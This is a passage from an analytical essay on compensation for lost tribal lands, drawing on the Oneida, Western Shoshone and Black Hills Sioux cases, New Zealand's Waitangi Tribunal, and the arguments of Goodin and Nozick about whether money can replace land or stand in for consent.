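Interest made a much greater difference than offsets or fees. The Commission could add it only if the United States had taken property under the Fifth Amendment, which meant land held under recognised title. In the great majority of claims, the tribe had instead lost aboriginal title or sold its land by treaty for too little, so it was paid what the land had been worth in the nineteenth century, with nothing added for the years since.

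Cost was the main reason for the rule. In an earlier case, a group of Oregon tribes had won about $3 million for their land and another $15 million in interest. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that interest on such claims could run into billions, and the Court took the interest away.

Congress closed the Court of Claims to tribes in 1863, and for decades afterwards they could sue only by special permission. The government saved money from a delay it had largely caused. The premise of measure fails here even if market value is the right standard, because an owner who receives the 1832 price in 1964 has not received the land's 1964 market value and has also lost the use of the money for 132 years.

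### The Wisconsin Oneida and Docket 75

Docket 75, which Tiro describes in detail, shows how these rules worked together. In 1822 representatives of the Oneida and Stockbridge, tribes then living in New York, made a treaty with the Menominee of Wisconsin for the right to share their land. President Monroe approved the treaty, which covered 3,931,000 acres. The government then cut the New York tribes' share to 569,120 acres through treaties in 1831 and 1832, and in 1838 the Oneida accepted a reservation of about 65,000 acres.

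In 1957 the Commission found the government liable to the New York tribes for their half interest in the whole tract, less the land they had actually received. Five years later it valued the tract at 80 cents an acre as of 1832. Its first award implies that it counted about 1.86 million acres.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Award at 80 cents an acre (1962) | $1,488,630 |
| Correction of an arithmetical error (1964) | −$35,806 |
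| Offsets | −$139,351 |
| Final award (1964) | $1,313,473 |
| Oneida share, appropriated in 1967 | $1,171,248 |

Most of the offsets were for land that the government had bought for the tribes or granted to them. They also included $40 for the funerals of poor tribal members in 1936. The offsets came to almost 10% of the award, much more than the average.

The award carried no interest. At an illustrative 5% simple interest, the final sum would have grown to about $10 million between 1832 and 1964.

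The Oneida spent 15% of the award on land, which the tribe later developed, and put the rest in a fund under a tribal committee. Members received payments only from the interest. This somewhat supports the premises of replacement and recipient, because a group still existed that could decide how to spend the money, and it bought land. But that 15% was about $176,000, and the claim was for a half interest in nearly four million acres.

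### What the awards came to, and what else tribes gained

When the Commission closed on 30 September 1978, it had made 274 awards covering 342 dockets and dismissed another 204 dockets. The awards totaled $818,172,606.64 before lawyers' fees, including about $121 million that was still open to appeal. This total combines awards made between 1951 and 1978 without adjusting for inflation.

The Court of Claims took over the unfinished dockets. Wishart estimates that tribes won another $400 million to $500 million there, which brings the total to between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. The last case ended in 2006. Wishart also cites a rough estimate that the average payment per person from the Commission's awards was under $1,000.

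There is still a reasonable case for the Commission. Over 60% of the dockets it decided ended in an award, compared with about 15% of the claims tribes had filed before 1946. The Commission also reported that some tribes had used their awards to build up their economies and that others had hired full-time lawyers. Tribes had learned to bring large cases, and experts' research had produced an enormous written record of tribal history. The Commission was not a neutral judge of its own work, but the Oneida experience supports part of this account.

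The Oneida also had a claim for about six million acres in New York State. In 1976 the Commission found that the Oneida had sold land in 1785 only because the governor had threatened them, and that in 1788 they "did not even realize they were selling anything". The findings were valuable, but the United States would not offer more than $3.3 million. By then the Wisconsin Oneida had a separate suit in the ordinary federal courts that might win back land. They feared that taking the money would weaken that suit, and in 1982 they withdrew their claim. They could do so because they did not yet have a final award.

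### New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal

A tribunal for old land claims does not have to be limited to money. New Zealand's parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints that the Crown had broken its 1840 treaty with the Maori. At first the Tribunal could consider only new breaches, but since 1985 it has been able to consider breaches dating back to 1840. It can recommend the return of land, changes in the law, protection for fisheries, or cash.

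Wishart finds that the Tribunal made a much more genuine effort than the Commission. The Commission sat in a small room near the White House and gave little weight to what tribal elders said. It had no Native American member until 1969. From 1982 the Tribunal often met on *marae*, the meeting places of Maori communities, and followed Maori rules for speaking and giving evidence.

His main example is the claim of Ngai Tahu, a tribe that had lost almost all of New Zealand's South Island. In its 1997 settlement the tribe received NZ$170 million, ownership of several islands, rights to 32 customary fishing grounds and the first option to buy surplus Crown land. The Crown also apologised. Of the tribe's 30,000 members, 93% approved the terms. The tribe's chief negotiator said the settlement was "not justice for our losses" but gave it something to build on.

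The Tribunal has weaknesses that the Commission did not have. Its recommendations bind the government only on some land that the Crown has transferred to state enterprises, and since 1993 it has been unable to recommend that the Crown buy private land for claimants. It is also slow, and by July 1998 it had reported, fully or in part, on 43 of 728 claims. Politics explains some of the difference between the two countries, as Wishart accepts, since Maori make up 14% of New Zealand's population and Native Americans make up about 1% of the US population.

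A Commission award was easier to enforce than a Tribunal recommendation, but Ngai Tahu could consider the whole settlement and refuse it. In the United States, tribes had that kind of choice only in compromise settlements, which became common after 1960 and needed the tribe's approval. A final judgment did not require the members' consent.

### The Western Shoshone claim

The Western Shoshone are a group of bands whose homeland covers much of Nevada. In the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley, they made peace with the United States and allowed travellers to cross their country. Many maintain that they have never given up the land, by that treaty or in any other way.

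According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which later examined the case, the Temoak Band filed the claim in 1951 on behalf of the "Western Shoshone Identifiable Group", alleging that the government had confiscated the land over time. In 1962 the Indian Claims Commission found that the Western Shoshone had held aboriginal title to 24,396,403 acres and had lost most of it through the "gradual encroachment" of settlers and the government. Valuing the land required a specific date, but the loss had been gradual, so in 1966 the Temoak claimants and the government agreed to use 1 July 1872.

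Nothing in particular happened to the land on that day. A writer for the Native American news outlet ICT calls the events of 1872 a "non-event", because the Shoshone still owned the land at the end of the year. An average date is a defensible way to calculate a price, but agreeing on when the land was taken also meant agreeing that it had been taken, which many Western Shoshone did not accept.

The Commission awarded just over $26 million in 1977. This included $4,604,600 for minerals removed before the agreed date in 1872, a portion the government appealed and lost. The remaining $21.5 million or so came to about 88 cents an acre. Because the claim rested on aboriginal title, the award included no interest for the century between 1872 and the award.

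By then the claimants had tried to stop the case. According to a brief that the United States (2007) filed in later litigation, other Western Shoshone tried to intervene, and the Temoak Band then decided to hire new lawyers and ask for a stay so that it could change its position. The government opposed any delay. The U.S. Court of Claims (1979) ruled that "far too much water had gone under the bridge even in 1974". Judge Nichols, who wrote the opinion, noted that the claimants had long argued that the government had taken the whole tract, and had therefore asked for money.

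That point is fair against the Temoak Band but weaker against people from other bands, who had not chosen the Temoak Band's lawyers or its argument. The Winnebago had lost their Iowa land in a similar way.

### How *United States v. Dann* defined payment

On 6 December 1979 a court clerk certified the award, which automatically appropriated the money and placed it in a trust account at the Treasury. The Secretary of the Interior was supposed to consult the Western Shoshone and send Congress a plan for distributing it. The Shoshone refused to cooperate, and the money stayed in the account.

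Meanwhile, the federal government was suing two Western Shoshone sisters, Mary and Carrie Dann, for trespass because they grazed livestock without a permit on 5,120 acres in northeastern Nevada. The sisters said their family had held the land since time immemorial. In 1977 a trial judge ruled that the Indian Claims Commission's 1962 decision had ended Western Shoshone title. The appeals court reversed him in 1978. It said that whatever both sides had assumed in the Commission case, they had not litigated whether the title was extinguished, and no tribunal had decided it.

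The trial judge then ruled against the sisters on another ground. Under the 1946 Act, payment of a claim was "a full discharge" of all demands concerning the same matter. He held that payment occurred in 1979, when the clerk certified the award. The appeals court reversed him again because the tribe could not get the money until there was a plan for distributing it.

In *United States v. Dann* (1985), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had paid the Western Shoshone when it moved $26 million from one of its accounts to another. Justice Brennan reasoned that Congress had created the Commission to settle claims with finality, and that a tribe could delay settlement indefinitely if payment had to wait for a distribution plan. He also relied on trust law, under which a debtor who pays the creditor's trustee has paid the debt, even if the creditor refuses to accept the money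 from the trustee. Here the United States was both the debtor and the tribe's trustee.

The Court left open whether the Danns might have individual rights to the land, but they could no longer rely on their people's title. By then the fund had grown to about $43 million, and the Western Shoshone had taken none of it.

### What the ruling means for consent

Brennan's rule works well for ordinary debts. A landlord who turns down the rent cannot then evict the tenant for failing to pay it. But the Western Shoshone who refused the award denied that they had ever parted with the land, and if they were right, there was no debt to pay. The appeals court had said in 1978 that the question of whether they had parted with it was undecided. After 1985 no court had to decide it, because the Treasury deposit had settled the matter.

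This is a serious problem for the premise of consent. In the compensation argument, payment makes up for a loss that everyone agrees has happened, but in *Dann* it also prevented the community from arguing that the loss had not happened. Payment had this effect whether or not the community accepted the money and whether or not the amount was fair.

The premise of enforcement is also poorly supported. The system worked in the sense that the United States paid promptly once the award was final. But the government had opposed the claim in court, and it then held the money as trustee for the claimants. A community that wanted to refuse payment had no independent trustee who could return the money.

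Finality has some value, because if a claimant could seek damages for 28 years and then ask for the land instead, everyone else who used the land would be uncertain of their position. Congress might also have been less willing to pay other tribes if it had thought that no payment would settle anything. The 1946 Act did not require a vote of all the members before the final award, though such a vote could have met both concerns, since it would have settled the matter and still let them refuse.

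The Danns took their complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They argued that they and others who still claimed the land had been unable to take part in the earlier proceedings or have their view properly represented. In 2002 that commission largely agreed, but its findings do not bind American courts.

Congress ended the stalemate over the money in 2004. The Western Shoshone Claims Distribution Act ordered the government to divide the fund, by then about $145 million, equally among people with at least one-quarter Western Shoshone ancestry. Many members wanted their share, and some had waited decades for it, but others still opposed taking it. Each person could decide what to do with the payment, but refusing it could not reopen the question of title. The law also meant that the money from the land claim would not remain in a common fund, unlike most of the Oneida award.

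In 2005, the Western Shoshone National Council again challenged the old proceedings, claiming about 60 million acres, far more than the Commission had recognised. In *Western Shoshone National Council v. United States*, Smith (2006) dismissed the suit, more than fifty years after the Temoak Band filed the original claim.

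## The Black Hills award and why the Sioux refuse it

The Sioux tribes have refused the government's payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota since 1980, although some of them live in the poorest counties in the United States. The money remains undistributed in a fund larger than that of the Western Shoshone, which Congress paid out in equal shares. A treaty recognised the Sioux's title to the land, so the Constitution entitled them to interest, which the Western Shoshone could not claim.

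In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States included the Black Hills in the Great Sioux Reservation and agreed that no cession of reservation land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it. After an army expedition found gold there in 1874, the government stopped keeping miners out, and Congress refused to fund more food for the Sioux unless they gave up the Hills. Only about 10% of the men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

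### How Congress could override the treaty

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a similar three-fourths clause in their treaty of 1867. In 1900 Congress provided for the sale of much of their reservation without the necessary signatures, and they sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty because it was the guardian of the tribes and their property. The Court refused to consider whether officials had used fraud or collected too few signatures. Congress had set aside farms and common pasture for the tribes and paid them $2 million for the rest. The Court called this "a mere change in the form of investment". It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and said any complaint about the price should go to Congress.

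Later courts kept the rule that Congress can break a treaty but stopped deferring to Congress on whether the government owed payment. In a 1937 Shoshone case, Justice Cardozo wrote that "spoliation is not management", meaning that the government could not keep tribal land or give it to others without paying. Judges then needed a way to tell management from spoliation, since the government may dispose of land without the tribe's consent in either case.

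The Court of Claims set out the Fort Berthold test in 1968, in a case brought by the Three Tribes of the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota. It reasoned that Congress can act as a tribe's trustee or take its land by eminent domain, but cannot do both at once. A court therefore asks whether Congress made a good-faith effort to give the tribe the full value of its land. If so, Congress acted as a trustee exchanging one asset for another, and no taking occurred. Otherwise, it took the land and owes just compensation, with interest from the date of the taking.

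### *United States v. Sioux Nation*

The Sioux first sued over the Black Hills in 1923 and lost in 1942. They lost again before the Indian Claims Commission in 1954, but got the case reopened four years later because their former lawyer had presented an inadequate record. In 1974 the Commission decided that Congress had taken the Hills and valued them at $17.1 million as of 1877. The Court of Claims then held that its 1942 judgment barred the claim for a taking. It doubted that American history contained "a more ripe and rank case" of dishonourable dealings, but would allow only a payment without interest for them.

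In 1974 Congress barred the government from deducting the cost of the food it had supplied, and in 1978 it told the Court of Claims to rehear the case without regard to the 1942 judgment. This time the Sioux won. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but by then the parties disagreed only about interest.

In his 1980 majority opinion, reproduced on Justia, Justice Blackmun approved the Fort Berthold test and found no sign that Congress had tried to pay full value for the Hills in 1877. Congress's main payment was a promise to feed the Sioux until they could support themselves. None of the commissioners, committees or legislators who supported the act had suggested that the food was worth as much as the Hills. Blackmun thought Congress had promised the food because the same act ended the Sioux's right to hunt over a vast area outside the reservation.

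The government replied that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on food, about two and a half times what the Hills were worth in 1877. Blackmun held that the test depends on what Congress was trying to do at the time, and nobody in 1877 had expected to feed the Sioux for so long.

Judging the exchange by Congress's intention helped the Sioux but could hurt another tribe. The court accepted that a trustee who honestly aims at full value is not at fault if the exchange later proves somewhat unequal. A tribe whose land Congress exchanges in good faith may therefore have to accept a moderate underpayment, whereas an ordinary owner can ask a court to set the exact price of condemned land. Blackmun did insist that judges check whether the price was adequate rather than take Congress at its word.

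Justice Rehnquist was the only dissenter. He objected mainly that the 1942 judgment was final and that Congress had in effect ordered a new trial, which only a court may do. He thought Congress could have given the Sioux the interest by passing a law, but their lawyer admitted that he could not persuade Congress "to go that far". Rehnquist also preferred the 1942 court's account of events, in which Congress gave food and 900,000 acres of grazing land in exchange for the Hills because it thought this best for both sides. He blamed the new account on "revisionist" historians and thought it unfair to judge people who had acted under pressure a century earlier. Blackmun answered that Rehnquist had not named any historian who shared his view.

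Rehnquist's history is the weaker part of his dissent, but his account of what Congress did is relevant to the premise of enforcement. The Sioux had already lost, and they could sue again only because the United States, the debtor, gave up a defence that had worked. Congress was free to keep that defence, and if it had, the United States would have owed no interest.

### How a veto became a right to payment

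Nobody in the 1980 case asked the Court to return the Hills. Blackmun noted that the Sioux did not dispute Congress's power to take the land in breach of the treaty, and argued only that it had to pay for it.

At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the government's lawyer, Louis Claiborne, noted the irony that if three-fourths of the men had signed in 1876, no court would have found a taking, however dishonourable the government's methods. The Sioux might have recovered the difference between a fair price and what they received, but no interest. They were in that position with a separate claim for the land they had ceded in the 1868 treaty, on which they had won more than $40 million before deductions.

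| What happens when Congress acquires treaty land | How the law treats it | What the tribe can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Enough members sign, but the price is unfair | An agreement, not a taking | The shortfall, without interest, under the 1946 Act |
| Too few sign, but Congress tries in good faith to pay full value | A trustee's exchange of assets | No just compensation beyond what Congress paid |
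| Too few sign, and Congress makes no such effort | A taking | Full market value, with interest |

The Black Hills fell into the last row, so the missing signatures added about $88 million in interest. The treaty established a property rule, under which the land could not leave the reservation unless the Sioux agreed. A century later, the courts enforced a liability rule, under which judges set the price.

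The middle row states the premise of consent as a legal rule. Congress may ignore the required signatures, and if it makes an honest attempt to pay full value, it owes the tribe nothing for ignoring them. Courts accept this rule as a way of dividing power between themselves and Congress, but the veto could still have had value apart from the price. The three-fourths clause had no exception for a good price, and the Sioux who negotiated it had just fought a war to keep settlers off their land.

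### What simple interest leaves out

At 5% simple interest, $17.1 million earns $855,000 a year, or about $88.1 million over the 103 years from 1877 to 1980. Adding the original sum gives about $105 million, though news reports often give the award as $102 million.

With simple interest, each year's $855,000 in interest earns no further interest. Annual compounding would have brought the total to $17.1 million × 1.05¹⁰³, or about $2.6 billion, which is about 25 times the total with simple interest.

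Interest is supposed to put the owner in the position of someone the government paid on time. The Supreme Court said in 1938 that an owner should receive "the full equivalent of that value paid contemporaneously with the taking". Simple interest did not give the Sioux that equivalent. If they had received $17.1 million in 1877 and spent the income every year, they would still have had the $17.1 million in 1980, and they would have had a century's use of the income. Instead, the $855,000 in interest due for 1878 arrived about a century late, with nothing added for the delay.

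The $2.6 billion figure is also an unreliable measure of the loss, because few investors could earn 5% a year for a century and spend none of it. But even 3%, compounded yearly, would have produced about $359 million, more than three times the award. The Court had refused to award the Cherokee compound interest in 1926, so the Sioux award followed precedent. The award still falls well short of what the premise of measure requires, even if the Hills were worth no more than their market price.

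### Reasons for refusing

Sioux leaders have given several reasons for refusing the money, and a person may accept some of them and not others.

Many Sioux say that accepting the award would amount to selling land that was seized from them. Tribal representatives made this argument in PBS NewsHour's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011), explaining that the land had never been for sale. Theresa Two Bulls, a former president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, also feared that the federal government would stop meeting its treaty obligations if the tribes took the money.

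Legally, withdrawing the money would probably change little. The government moved the award into a trust account in July 1980, and under the 1985 ruling in *Dann* such a deposit counts as payment even if the tribe never touches it. A columnist for Native Sun News Today similarly argued in *There's more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye* (2019) that the Hills "have already been sold". But the government never obtained the consent that the treaty required, and many people would treat taking the money now as consent, so refusing it at least denies the government that argument.

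The Hills are also sacred to the Sioux. Mario Gonzalez, the Oglala Sioux Tribe's lawyer, called them "the spiritual center of the Sioux nation" in the PBS report. In 1980 Claiborne told the justices that the land was "relatively useless to them", because the Sioux did not mine it, hardly farmed it and found no large game there. This may have been roughly right about economic use, and an appraiser would have had little reason to consider anything else. Psychologists call commitments that people refuse to trade for money "sacred values", and someone who holds the Hills sacred in this sense would refuse any payment.

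Others object that the sum is too small. It is based on the land's 1877 value, and leaders told PBS that even $1.3 billion was a fraction of the value of the gold, timber and minerals since taken from the land. They also doubted that the money would last. If the government divided $1.3 billion among a hypothetical 100,000 people, each would receive $13,000. Lionel Bordeaux, president of a tribal university on the Rosebud Reservation, predicted that people would be broke again within a week or two.

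In 1875 a federal commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, and Sioux leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. This counts against the claim that no Sioux leader ever considered a sale. However, asking for almost 12 times the offer may have been a way of saying no, and the leaders who named the figure could not have made a valid sale without the signatures of three-fourths of the men. If a court had awarded $70 million as of 1877, with the same simple interest, the total in 1980 would have been about $430 million.

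The Sioux also refuse the award because the lawyers who won it may have had no authority to seek it for the Oglala. According to Wilson, in *Setting record straight on the Black Hills Claim*, the Oglala's contract with their claims lawyer expired in 1975 and they never renewed it. A few days after the Supreme Court's decision, Gonzalez learned that this lawyer had conceded Congress's power to break the treaty. On 18 July 1980 he filed a new suit for the Oglala, asking for title to the Hills and $11 billion for the loss of their use. He also obtained an order stopping the government from paying the Oglala share, so that the government could not argue that payment had ended their title.

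Judge Schatz eventually dismissed the suit because he had no jurisdiction to return land to a tribe, so he did not have to decide whether the lawyer had acted without authority. The Oglala lost on appeal. The objection that the lawyer lacked authority is serious, much like those of the Winnebago and the Western Shoshone, but it covers only the Oglala; the other Sioux tribes did not join the suit. The columnist in Native Sun News Today adds that the tribes had hired the lead lawyer, Arthur Lazarus, to get them money, and that he did. His team received $10 million.

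Finally, refusing the money keeps the claim alive politically. A large unclaimed fund is a reminder of the dispute, and a tribe that has spent its award will find it harder to persuade Congress that anything remains to be settled. During his 2008 campaign, Barack Obama said that neither the courts nor the government should force the Sioux to take the money, and that he was open to negotiating "innovative solutions".

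A larger award and a properly authorised settlement would address the complaints about the amount and the lawyers, but other objections would remain. In 2011, Edward Charging Elk, a member of the Rosebud Sioux Tribe, proposed that the government return 1.3 million acres, that the tribes accept the fund as back rent, and that the government pay about $7 million a year in future rent. He was willing to accept the same money as payment for the use of the land, but not for its title. People who share his view object to what the payment would mean, which the compensation argument leaves out because it concerns only whether the amount is right.

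### What refusal has achieved

So far, the Sioux have not regained the Black Hills by refusing the award. Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey introduced a bill in 1985 to return federally held land there, and reintroduced it in 1987. A California congressman introduced an amended version in 1990. All of these bills failed. Wilson recalls that South Dakota's own members of Congress opposed the first bill and that one of its senators, Tom Daschle, set up an association to fight it. The Sioux were also divided. Some tribal leaders backed a rival plan from a California millionaire, Phil Stevens, and in the confusion Bradley withdrew his sponsorship.

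None of these campaigns has aimed to remove the people who now live in the Hills. By 2011 tribal leaders were asking for unused federal land, along with shared management or rent, but not for private land or Mount Rushmore.

Refusal has also made negotiation harder, because it depends on unity among the tribes, and even the first steps towards a settlement can look like betrayal. In 2013 the Oglala council asked its president, Bryan Brewer, to hire a leading law firm to respond to Obama's offer. Someone leaked the confidential draft contract, and other Sioux accused the tribe of planning to sell the Hills. Brewer announced that he would not support taking any of the money unless the other tribes and the treaty council agreed, and the firm withdrew. Wilson, herself a tribal member, thought the critics had mistaken a negotiation for a sale and thrown away a historic opportunity.

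The clearest benefit of the refusal is that the fund still belongs to the tribes as groups. In Wilson's account, the government would have divided the award into per capita payments in 1981 if the Oglala suit had not delayed it. Because the tribes missed a legal deadline for a distribution plan, distributing the money now would require a new act of Congress. This partly supports the premise of recipient, because the communities survived and have kept a large sum in common for more than four decades. But they have done so by not spending it, so the fund has not replaced anything the Hills provided.

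The campaign for the land has revived. Rooney (2026), in *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*, reported in June that nine tribes had passed resolutions supporting legislation to return federal land. The legislation could cover about 1.2 million acres, according to Native News Online. The proposal is still at an early stage and would not affect private property. Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale* adds that it would not settle or alter the Sioux's claims under the 1868 treaty. Unlike an award, it could return some land without requiring the tribes to give up their claim to the rest. The advocacy group NDN Collective, which promotes the plan, called the nine resolutions historic. They show more agreement than the tribes reached in 2013 or over Bradley's bill, but Congress would still have to pass the legislation.

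Sioux groups have gained small amounts of land and influence by other means. A nonprofit organisation on the Cheyenne River Reservation bought nearly 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a sacred site, as Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2026 tribal leaders and the US Forest Service signed an agreement to manage more than 13,000 acres of the Black Elk Wilderness together, according to Bull (2026). The United States still owns the land covered by that agreement.

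A dispute over Pe' Sla, a high meadow in the Hills that the Sioux use for prayer and ceremonies, shows what the tribes can do without a veto. In May, Buffalo's Fire (2026) reported on a lawsuit accusing the Forest Service of skipping environmental and cultural reviews before it allowed a company to drill for graphite nearby. Unlike the Bad River Band, which could refuse a pipeline, the tribes could not forbid the drilling. North Country Now's *A rare win in Indian Country* (2026) describes how united opposition still drove the company out. But South Dakota has about 8,800 active mining claims, covering some 17% of the Black Hills, and the tribes cannot expect to mount such a campaign against each one.

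It is hard to know how much of this is due to the refusal, since tribes can buy land or oppose a mine whether or not they have accepted an award. The refusal has more to do with the bills, because "the Black Hills are not for sale" has been the movement's slogan since Gonzalez used it in a radio interview in 1980.

### Members who want the money

Some members disagree with the leaders. In 2011 unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation, home of the Oglala, was above 80%, and life expectancy was close to Haiti's. A payment of several thousand dollars would matter a great deal to a family in those conditions, even if it did not last. Two Bulls acknowledged that some members wanted to accept the money, but said those members did not understand the harm accepting it would do.

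In *Different Horse v. Salazar*, a group of Sioux members asked a federal court to make the government distribute the fund, which had by then passed $900 million. Their lawyer, Wanda Howey-Fox, argued that the tribes were waiting for land that would never be returned. The court dismissed the suit. In any event, only Congress can fix the problem of the missed deadline.

These members have a reasonable complaint. The award is for a loss that their own ancestors suffered, and refusing it hurts the poorest people most. Some may believe that the Hills were wrongly taken but still think that the land is gone and that the money is the only part of the claim they will ever see.

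The treaty protected the land as common property and did not allow any individual to sell a share of it. If each member could withdraw a share of the fund, the withdrawals would use it up for those who wanted to keep it as a bargaining asset. A collective decision by the tribes avoids this but binds members who disagree. The treaty addressed disagreement by requiring a vote in which three-fourths of the men approved. The present refusal rests on decisions by tribal governments, which need not show how many members support them.

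### The fund today

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026), the Interior Department and the Treasury are mainly responsible for managing money that the United States holds for tribes. Ross Swimmer, who oversaw the Black Hills account from 2003 to 2009, told PBS that the government has to keep such money in very safe investments, mainly its own securities. He put the fund at $1 billion after 30 years and called that "not a bad return".

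If the PBS estimate of $1.3 billion in 2011 is right, the award had grown about twelvefold in 31 years. The original $17.1 million had grown only about sixfold in the previous 103. Interest rates were high in the 1980s, but the way interest was added also changed. The court had added only simple interest for the years before the government paid, but once the money was in the account, its earnings could be reinvested.

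Nobody outside the government and the tribes appears to know the current balance. Press estimates are of limited use, since some from 2025 still put it at "over $1 billion", the level Swimmer described more than a decade earlier. Growing at only 2% a year, $1.3 billion in 2011 would have become about $1.7 billion by 2025.

In *US v Sioux Nation funds*, Williams (2023) used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Bureau of Indian Affairs for records about the management of the award. The Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs' office replied in April 2023 that it had none. Records may still exist, because another part of the Interior Department, the Bureau of Trust Funds Administration, handles the investments.

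CNN then asked the department for its most recent statement of the balance. *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request* (Nauman, 2025) reports that the department notified the tribe of the request in February 2025 and that the tribe objected in March. The tribe argued that the figure was confidential financial information, and that making it public would lead businesses to drive harder bargains with the tribes and allow individuals to press them for immediate distributions. Its president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an underhanded way to get the tribe to accept the award implicitly. He also asked for talks with the Interior Secretary about settling the claim without selling the land. Nobody appears to have reported whether the department released the figure.

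The tribe's worry about pressure is realistic, since a published balance would let members work out roughly what each might receive. But the tribe refuses the money on those members' behalf, and without the figure they cannot judge what the refusal costs them.

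## Whether money can replace what land provides

Sioux governments refuse the Black Hills award while some members want their share. A larger sum would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what money can do. Philosophers have examined the premise of replacement, which is that money can buy what the land provided. They have also examined the moral side of the premise of consent, which is whether people who lose a veto but receive full payment still have grounds for complaint.

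### Goodin's two kinds of compensation

Robert Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways of making up for a loss. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg or a sighted secretary for someone who has gone blind. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue different ends, so that they are as satisfied overall as before. Goodin's example is a bereaved person who receives a Mediterranean cruise.

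Economists usually assume that a person has lost nothing if she ends up with a combination of goods she likes as much as the old one. Goodin replies that she may be as well off but "differently off", and that governments already treat this as important. In the 1970s, Oxford researchers studied 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost abilities, and the rest replaced lost income or covered extra costs. Similarly, governments provide wheelchair ramps and talking books, but no monogamous country lets a blind man take a second wife as compensation.

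In Goodin's view, only means-replacing compensation can justify a harm that would otherwise be wrong. Most people accept that a state needs a good reason to take from one person and give to another, even if total welfare stays the same. Goodin thinks the same applies within a single life. A state that destroys one of your projects and pays for another has redistributed resources among your ends without asking you. This makes your life less coherent. Some people don't mind that, so Goodin adds an argument from autonomy. Suppose someone sells your house without your permission and gets an excellent price. The sale violated your autonomy even if you would have accepted that price.

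Goodin is a utilitarian, so he does not believe anything is beyond all trade-offs. He points out that painters sell unique paintings, and that a government may have other good reasons to build an airport that destroys homes. But the government cannot claim that paying the people it displaced leaves them with no complaint.

### A farm, a house and a sacred mountain

Suppose a tribe runs a farm purely for income. If the government takes it and pays market value, the tribe can buy a similar farm and go on as before. Goodin argues that the main advantage of market value is the existence of a market where the owner can find a replacement, and that the price matters less.

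However, the tribe also governed the old farm, and a seller cannot pass on that power. In the 1990s the Oneida Indian Nation of New York bought back parcels inside its historic reservation and refused to pay property tax on them. The US Supreme Court ruled against the tribe in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), holding that buying the land did not restore the tribe's sovereignty over it after about two centuries in other hands. The tribe could ask the Interior Department to take the land into trust. A tribe can therefore replace its income on the open market, but it needs the federal government's help to replace its power to govern territory, and that same government may have taken the original land.

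A house is harder to replace than a farm run for income. Another house can provide shelter and a garden, but not the same neighbours. When a British commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving. Eight percent said they would not move at any price, about the same share as in Nadler and Diamond's first experiment. Goodin thinks these people would probably agree that they would be better off, in some sense, with £5 million in place of a £5,000 house. He thinks they meant that money could not replace their friends.

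A sacred mountain has no substitute. Money might pay for clinics and scholarships, but those serve ends other than worship there. Goodin says that things we value for their history are irreplaceable, which is why even a perfect copy of a painting is a fake. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on island peoples who may lose their countries, applies his distinction to homelands and concludes that means-replacing and ends-displacing compensation both fail, and that the latter may even contribute to the harm. The Sioux who regard the award as payment for something they never sold would probably agree.

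These classifications depend on how one describes the end. Thousands of farms will do if a family's end is to earn a living from farming, but only one will if it is to farm the valley where their grandparents are buried. The owner has an interest in describing the end narrowly and the payer in describing it broadly, as the government's lawyer did in 1980 when he told the Supreme Court that the Black Hills were of little use to the Sioux. Goodin believes in "taking people as we find them", which favours the owner's description, but he does not explain how an outsider could check it.

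He does offer some evidence that people behave as if the distinction were real. They spend far more to prevent an irreplaceable loss than to insure against it. Thieves stole a Constable painting worth £100,000 that was insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the owners had never meant to sell it and could not have replaced it, so there was no point in insuring it for more. Someone who shows little interest in compensation may therefore value the thing very highly.

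### Nozick on harms that are paid for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary around them. He asked the more general question of why anyone should forbid others to cross that boundary if they pay full compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Nozick assumed that victims could easily collect what they were owed, so his question is about consent and not enforcement.

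Part of Nozick's answer is that some boundary crossings cause fear. A man who slips, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 may think himself lucky. But if a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month jumping at noises. If such attacks were legal, everyone would be afraid, but the attackers would compensate only the people whose arms they broke. Nozick admitted that not every crossing causes fear. He would not spend a month worrying that someone might take his car if he knew he would be fully compensated, including for the inconvenience.

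Fear is a good argument for giving a community a veto over land it could not bear to lose. After the Supreme Court let Congress override the Kiowa treaty in 1903, every tribe with a treaty had reason to worry, including tribes that lost no more land and so were never owed compensation. But a tribe might not fear losing a gravel pit if it knew it would be fully compensated, just as Nozick said he would not fear losing his car. He also suspected that people who grew up with such risks might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibiting takings without consent.

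Nozick's other main argument is about how the gains from an exchange are divided. Suppose the 100 households in the earlier example would leave for $33 million, and a developer would pay up to $50 million for the site. At any price in between, both sides gain. Full compensation sets the price at $33 million, so the developer keeps all $17 million of the gain. If they had bargained and agreed on the midpoint of $41.5 million, each side would have gained $8.5 million. Nozick saw no reason why the buyer should always get the most favourable price.

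This argument applies equally to communities and individuals, as Bad River's dealings with Enbridge illustrate. A court could try to award what Nozick called "market compensation", the price the parties would have agreed on, but he thought the best way to discover that price was to let them negotiate.

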